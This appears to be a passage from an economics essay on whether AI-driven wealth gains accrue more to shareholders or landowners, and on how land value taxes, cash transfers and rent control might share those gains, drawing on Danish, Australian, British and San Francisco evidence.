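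Listed companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft have gained far more, but it is hard to say how much of their rise is due to AI. The gain in the value of all shares that American households own gives an upper limit. According to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), households between the 90th and 99th percentiles of wealth held $12.6 trillion of shares at the end of 2022 and $24.0 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If they owned 36.9 percent of all household shares throughout, as they did in mid-2025, the total rose from about $34 trillion to $65 trillion, a gain of $31 trillion.

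This method gives a rise of $9.4 trillion for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Megaw's figure for that quarter is $10.7 trillion, which also counts shares that households own indirectly, so the estimate seems reasonable. Some of the $31 trillion is money that households put into shares, and some is inflation. The table shows how much residential land values would have to rise to match AI's part of the $31 trillion.

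| AI's part of the rise in shares | Gain | Equal to a rise in land values of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.1 trillion | 16% |
| One third | $10.3 trillion | 53% |
| Half | $15.5 trillion | 79% |

If AI caused only about 6 percent of the rise in share values, the resulting gain would match that from a 10 percent rise in the value of all residential land. If share prices had fallen by a fifth since the middle of 2026, AI would need to have caused 11 percent of the rise. Its actual contribution is very probably larger than either figure. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) attributes the recent rally to AI. It reports that stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

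A 10 percent rise in land values is also much more than AI seems to have caused so far. If the San Francisco metro area's $692 billion of homes had all risen by 14.4 percent, as the median sale price did in the year to March 2026, their owners would have gained about $100 billion, or a twentieth of the $1.96 trillion. Most American homeowners live far from any AI boom. According to the Federal Reserve, the real estate owned by households between the 50th and 90th percentiles grew by only 2.3 percent in 2025, while the stocks owned by those between the 90th and 99th percentiles grew by 18 percent.

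Nationally, shares in AI companies are a much larger source of new wealth and inequality than land. Land could catch up only if AI made locations much scarcer across the country, or if AI companies lost much of their value.

### In a booming city

Gains from shares and from housing are closer in size in San Francisco. Redfin estimates that the two companies' staff would have about $198 billion after tax, twice the $100 billion that homeowners in the metro area would gain from a year's rise in house prices. But homes in the whole Bay Area are worth about $2.5 trillion, so an 8 percent rise across the region would equal the staff's entire stake. Local staff and investors also own shares in companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, so the total dollar gain from shares may well be larger even there.

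For most residents, though, housing matters more, because few of them own many shares in AI companies. If the median home rose by 14.4 percent to $1.7 million, its owner gained about $214,000 in a year. By the Federal Reserve figures above, the average American household between the 50th and 90th percentiles gained about $64,000 from shares of all kinds between the end of 2022 and mid-2026. A San Francisco tenant who has to move now pays about $11,000 a year more for a one-bedroom apartment than a year ago. The wealth gap between two teachers with the same salary, one who bought a house in 2015 and one who rents, is therefore growing quickly, even though neither works in AI. In a booming city, land creates more inequality than shares do among people outside the AI industry, while shares create the gap between them and the people inside it.

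## Can taxes and transfers share out gains that end up in land?

A tax on land value is the most direct way to share gains that end up in land. In theory it does little economic harm, because nobody can respond by supplying less land. The practical difficulties are valuing the land, treating recent buyers fairly and keeping voters' support. Cash payments can also help people facing high rents, and landlords probably capture only part of the money through higher rents if recipients can live where they like. Rent control protects tenants who already have a lease, but landlords in San Francisco offered fewer rental homes after the city extended it.

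### What the tax does to the price

Suppose a site earns $20,000 a year in land rent, buyers want a return of 5 percent, and nobody expects the rent to grow. The site is worth $20,000 / 0.05, or $400,000. If the government introduces a permanent tax that takes half of the rent, the owner keeps $10,000 a year and the site is worth $200,000. The next buyer pays half as much, receives half as much and still earns 5 percent. The whole loss falls on whoever owned the site when the government announced the tax, even though later owners make the payments.

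The owner cannot pass a land tax on by charging more. The tenant pays $20,000 because that is what the location is worth compared with other places, and the tax does not make the location any better. An owner who asks for $30,000 loses the tenant and still owes the tax. Tenants do eventually pay part of a tax on buildings, because builders can stop building. If builders need $20,000 a year to cover the cost of a home and a new tax adds $2,000, they wait for rents to rise before building more.

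Many land taxes charge a percentage of the site's price instead of a share of its rent. The earlier formula then becomes

price = rent / (discount rate + tax rate − growth rate).

With a 5 percent tax on the price and no growth, the site is worth $20,000 / 0.10, or $200,000. The yearly tax is $10,000, so this tax also takes half of the rent. The two taxes have different effects in a boom. The table shows what happens if news about AI leads buyers to expect rents to grow by 1 percent a year.

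| | No tax | Tax takes half the rent | Tax is 5% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the news | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Price after the news | $500,000 | $250,000 | $222,000 |
| Owner's gain | $100,000 | $50,000 | $22,000 |

The tax on the price shares more of the gain, and does so before rents rise. But it also raises the owner's yearly bill from $10,000 to about $11,100, even though the growth may never happen.

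### Evidence from Denmark

Danish towns have taxed land separately from buildings since 1926. In 2007 a reform merged 270 municipalities into 98, and each merged municipality had to choose a single land tax rate. The rate rose by an average of 0.34 percentage points in 139 areas and fell by 0.26 points in 105.

Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, compared 211,209 house sales in these areas. In 2003, before the government announced the reform, average prices were almost the same in both groups. By 2007, houses cost 78,000 kroner less, or about 5 percent, in the areas where the tax rose. Høj and colleagues estimated that each extra krone of yearly tax lowered the price of a house by about 43 kroner. Buyers should take that much off the price if the tax is permanent and their discount rate is 2.3 percent, which is close to Danish interest rates at the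 time. The result fits the theory that the price reflects the full tax.

Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared neighboring towns that joined the same new municipality, followed repeat sales of the same homes until 2019, and predicted each town's tax change from 1995 data. Their estimates rule out a full price response unless buyers' discount rate was above 8 percent. They reproduced the earlier result, but it disappeared when they left out vacation homes and adjusted for how many each area had. Prices in areas with many vacation homes were already moving differently around the time of the reform.

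The later study has the stronger design, so the Danish evidence supports the theory less strongly than it first seemed to. Nielsson and colleagues suggest that landlords passed the tax on, since Danish rent rules often allow this. That explanation fits rented apartments better than single-family houses, which are mostly owner-occupied and whose prices did not react either. Buyers may also have overlooked the change because it was small. The average increase was about $510 a year on land worth $150,000, and buyers would be much more likely to notice a tax that took half the rent.

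If buyers ignore the tax completely, the example site still sells for $400,000, and each new owner earns 2.5 percent instead of 5. Future buyers then share the cost with current owners. The government still collects the tax, but it takes less from the people who received the gain. The evidence agrees with the theory's other main prediction. Nielsson and colleagues found that higher land taxes did not reduce construction. The taxes also did not lead owners to develop empty plots sooner, which some supporters hope they will do.

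### Valuing land that nobody sells

Bare plots are rarely sold in city centers, so assessors must estimate what the land under a building would sell for. *What would a land value tax actually do?* (Neidle, 2026) cites a comparison of three American jurisdictions in which land values differed by 23 to 44 percent, depending on the method. In Wales, several research teams that tested methods for the government agreed on where land is expensive but not on how much it is worth, and no method was accurate enough for a real tax. Denmark stopped updating its valuations in 2013, after auditors found that three quarters of house valuations bore no relation to market prices.

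Valuation errors matter more when the tax is high. If a tax is meant to take half of the $20,000 rent and the assessor values the site 44 percent too high, the owner owes $14,400 and still has a reason to keep the site. If the tax is meant to take 85 percent, the same error raises the bill from $17,000 to $24,480, which is more than the site earns, so the owner would do better to abandon it. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the rate well below the full rent. Denmark now taxes only 80 percent of the estimated value.

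Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, argue that assessors should value the land first and treat the building as the remainder. Suppose a bare site would sell for $100,000, but its owner spent $100,000 on an unsuitable building and the property is worth only $150,000. Subtracting the cost of the building gives a land value of $50,000, so the owner would pay half as much land tax as a neighbor who used an identical site well. Assessors can avoid this by mapping land values from sales of bare plots and of houses that buyers then tear down. New South Wales, in Australia, values about 2.7 million parcels of land every year.

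Neidle thinks land may be easier to tax than whole properties. An assessor can estimate a location's value from public data, but valuing the whole property requires going inside to find out whether the kitchen is worth £2,000 or £300,000.

### People who have just bought

An owner who paid $400,000 for the example site a week before the announcement loses as much as one who inherited it. If the buyer borrowed $300,000, the site is now worth $100,000 less than the loan.

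Neidle modeled a tax of 1.28 percent of land value to replace two existing taxes on English homes, council tax (a yearly local tax) and stamp duty (a tax on purchases). Two teachers who had just paid £520,000 for a home in Islington, London, would owe about £3,600 more a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the price of their home would fall by about 17 percent, even though future buyers would pay no stamp duty. Some homes in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, would rise in price by 40 to 70 percent, and the gain would go to whoever owned them at the time. Neidle stresses that these figures are rough, and the price changes would be about half as large at a discount rate of 6 percent.

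A government could give recent buyers credit for the stamp duty they paid, or phase in the tax. If it were phased in over ten years, the teachers' first increase would be £360. Phasing in the tax also reduces the fall in price. If the tax on the example site rose evenly to $10,000 over 20 years and buyers believed the plan, the price would drop by about $131,000 instead of $200,000. The Australian Capital Territory began a 20-year switch from stamp duty to land taxes in 2012, without a crash. Older owners with little income could postpone payment until they sell or die, though few people use such schemes where they exist.

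A government that mainly wants to share future gains could tax only increases in land value after a set date. A recent buyer would owe nothing unless the land rose in value after that date. Taiwan taxes increases in land value in addition to its yearly land tax. In San Francisco, though, buyers in 2026 have already paid for some of the expected AI boom, and a land tax that starts later would not tax the gains of the owners who sold to them.

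### Who would win and lose?

In Neidle's model, at least 63 percent of people would pay less than now, but those who pay more would notice a large yearly bill, and governments often give way to them. In October 2026, the premier of Victoria, Australia, promised to reverse a land tax increase introduced to pay off pandemic debt, according to The Queenslander's *Controversial post-COVID land tax to be rolled back* (2026). Fahey (2026), writing for a group that supports land taxes, reports in *Land tax retreat is a betrayal of working Victorians* that the change would remove about 250,000 people from the tax. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has favored a land value tax for years, but Lacey (2026), in *Budget 2026*, found "almost no real major announcements" in his government's first budget.

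Supporters had more success in New Zealand, where a party that wants a land value tax and a cash payment to every citizen entered Parliament in November 2026 (Hoskins 2026, *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand*). The payment matters politically because it gives voters something in return for the tax. The table shows the estimated effect of taxing half of the rent from residential land in the United States and paying out the money equally. The calculation uses the earlier estimates of the land's total value, $19.6 trillion, and its distribution by wealth, and assumes that land earns 5 percent of its value a year.

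| Average per household | Yearly tax | Yearly payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $50,880 | $3,770 | −$47,110 |
| Next 9% | $12,900 | $3,770 | −$9,130 |
| Next 40% | $4,330 | $3,770 | −$560 |
| Bottom half | $730 | $3,770 | +$3,040 |

The average household just above the middle would lose slightly, and those with expensive homes or large mortgages could lose far more. These losses make the tax hard to pass even though the rich bear most of its burden. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022) find in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation* that a government that cared only about efficiency should tax land value fully, but concern for who bears the burden can justify a lower rate.

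Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, would be another obstacle in California. It limits the general property tax to 1 percent of a property's assessed value. That value starts at the purchase price and can rise by at most 2 percent a year until the property sells or the owner builds on it. San Francisco homeowners who bought long ago would therefore pay almost no extra tax if an AI boom doubled the value of their land. Taxing that gain every year would require a change to the state constitution.

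### Taxing land when wages shrink

If machines did most of the work, governments would need a replacement for taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise when people work less as it increases. If *L* is labor's share of output and hours fall by *e* percent for each 1 percent cut in take-home pay, the limit as a share of output is

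*L* / (1 + *e* × *L*).

If *e* is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when workers earn 60 percent of output, and 18 percent when they earn 20 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to raise most of the revenue at first. Landowners would also pay these taxes when they spend their rent. In an economy without wages, a 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on land rent combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Taxes on land and other fixed factors raise only limited revenue today, but they become more valuable as wages shrink. In Korinek's earlier model with Stiglitz, landowners gain as machines multiply, which suggests that revenue from these taxes could grow just when governments need it.

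Fixed factors could also include radio frequencies, satellite orbits and unique datasets. Korinek and Lockwood warn that some factors only look fixed, and that taxing them heavily would reduce investment. The premium for land with a grid connection probably only looks fixed too. Later, if AI systems owned most capital and reinvested their earnings instead of spending them on people, governments would have to tax that capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year.

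Korinek and Lockwood also discuss public funds that own shares in AI companies. Nationally, company shares have gained much more than land, so these funds could capture more of the gains from AI than a land tax could.

### How much could a land tax replace?

Kumhof and colleagues simulated a much larger land tax in a model of the American economy based on data from 2015. Over 20 years, the yearly rate rises from 0.55 to 5.55 percent of land value, and the government uses the money to cut other taxes.

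| Reform | Output | Gain to households, as a share of consumption | Land price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land tax, mainly to cut taxes on capital income | +14.8% | +3.4% | −38% |
| Land tax, to cut other taxes in proportion | +11.1% | +2.8% | −45% |
| Wealth tax on land and other capital, same revenue | +6.9% | +1.9% | −17% |

Most of the extra output comes from the tax cuts, which lead people to invest and work more. The land tax pays for the cuts without causing similar harm. Hou, Kumhof and Shao, in *The Potential and Utility of Land Value Taxation*, find a similar result for China, where replacing consumption taxes with land taxes raises output, while replacing consumption taxes with income taxes lowers it.

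These gains are large for a tax change, but they depend on land making up about half the value of all physical assets. If land's share is 40 percent, the first reform raises output by 13.4 percent. A more serious problem is that the version with the largest gain cuts taxes on capital income from 37 percent to less than 10 percent. Shareholders have gained far more from AI than landowners have, so this reform would tax the smaller winners to benefit the larger ones. A government that wants to share the gains from AI would do better to cut taxes on wages or pay the money out, and accept less growth.

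### Would landlords absorb cash payments?

Whether transfers can share out these gains depends on whether people keep the money when they move. In Moretti's two-city model, paying $10,000 a year only to residents of the city that builds slowly would act like a local raise, so people would move there and rents would rise by $6,667. If recipients can live anywhere, the payment gives nobody a reason to move, and rents in the model do not change.

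People with more money may also want more space, which the model leaves out. Suppose every household in a city earns $60,000, pays $20,000 in rent and receives $6,000 a year, and that a 10 percent rise in income makes people want 7 percent more housing. The earlier formula, with a demand elasticity of 0.7, gives these results:

| Supply elasticity | Rise in yearly rent | Share of the payment that goes to rent |
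|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new homes) | $2,000 | 33% |
| 0.5 | $1,170 | 19% |
| 3 | $380 | 6% |

If only displaced workers receive the payment, and they are a tenth of households, rents rise by $200 when nobody can build, so each recipient keeps $5,800 of the $6,000. But the other nine-tenths of households also pay $200 more, so landlords still collect a third of the total paid out, mostly from people who received nothing. In practice, payments to displaced workers would replace lost wages, so they would mainly stop rents from falling.

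Evidence from housing vouchers, which pay part of a poor tenant's rent, is mixed. *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing* (Susin, 2002) compared 90 large American metro areas and estimated that vouchers had raised rents for poor households by 16 percent. Poor households without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more, while recipients gained only $5.8 billion. But places with many vouchers may differ in other ways that affect rents. *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (Eriksen and Ross, 2015) followed the same homes while the government issued more vouchers and found no overall effect on rents. Rents did rise for homes priced near the program's limit, most of all in cities where it is hard to build.

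Fack (2006), in *Are Housing Benefit an Effective Way to Redistribute Income?*, estimated that each extra euro of French housing benefit raised new recipients' rents by 78 cents. Housing benefits may push rents up more than cash does, because people can spend them only on housing.

There is less evidence on cash payments. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Local prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, even though the payments were very large compared with the local economy. But families there can usually build a home on their own land, unlike renters in San Francisco. Cash experiments in American cities have paid too few people to move a city's rents. The effect of large payments on rents in a city with scarce housing is therefore untested, but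 the arithmetic suggests that landlords would take a noticeable part of the money, though not most of it.

### Rent control

Rent control shares the gains from land by limiting what landlords can charge. In 1994 San Francisco voters extended it to small apartment buildings built before 1980. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compares these buildings with similar ones built slightly later, which the law did not cover, and tracks where the tenants of both groups lived in the following years.

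Tenants in the newly covered buildings were about 20 percent less likely to move, and more of them stayed in San Francisco. An early draft of the study valued the benefit at $2,300 to $6,600 per person a year. But landlords of covered buildings cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 percent, either selling to people who wanted to live there themselves or redeveloping. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this raised rents across the city by 5.1 percent, so later tenants paid for part of what the first tenants gained.

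Landlords in California can raise the rent to the market level when a tenant leaves, which is one likely reason for the recent rise in eviction notices. Stricter limits on conversions and evictions would keep more apartments in the rental market, but they would not help newcomers looking for a home. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the government could instead insure tenants against rent increases through subsidies or tax credits. A land tax could fund this without giving landlords an extra reason to stop renting out their buildings, because they would owe the same tax whether they rented or sold.
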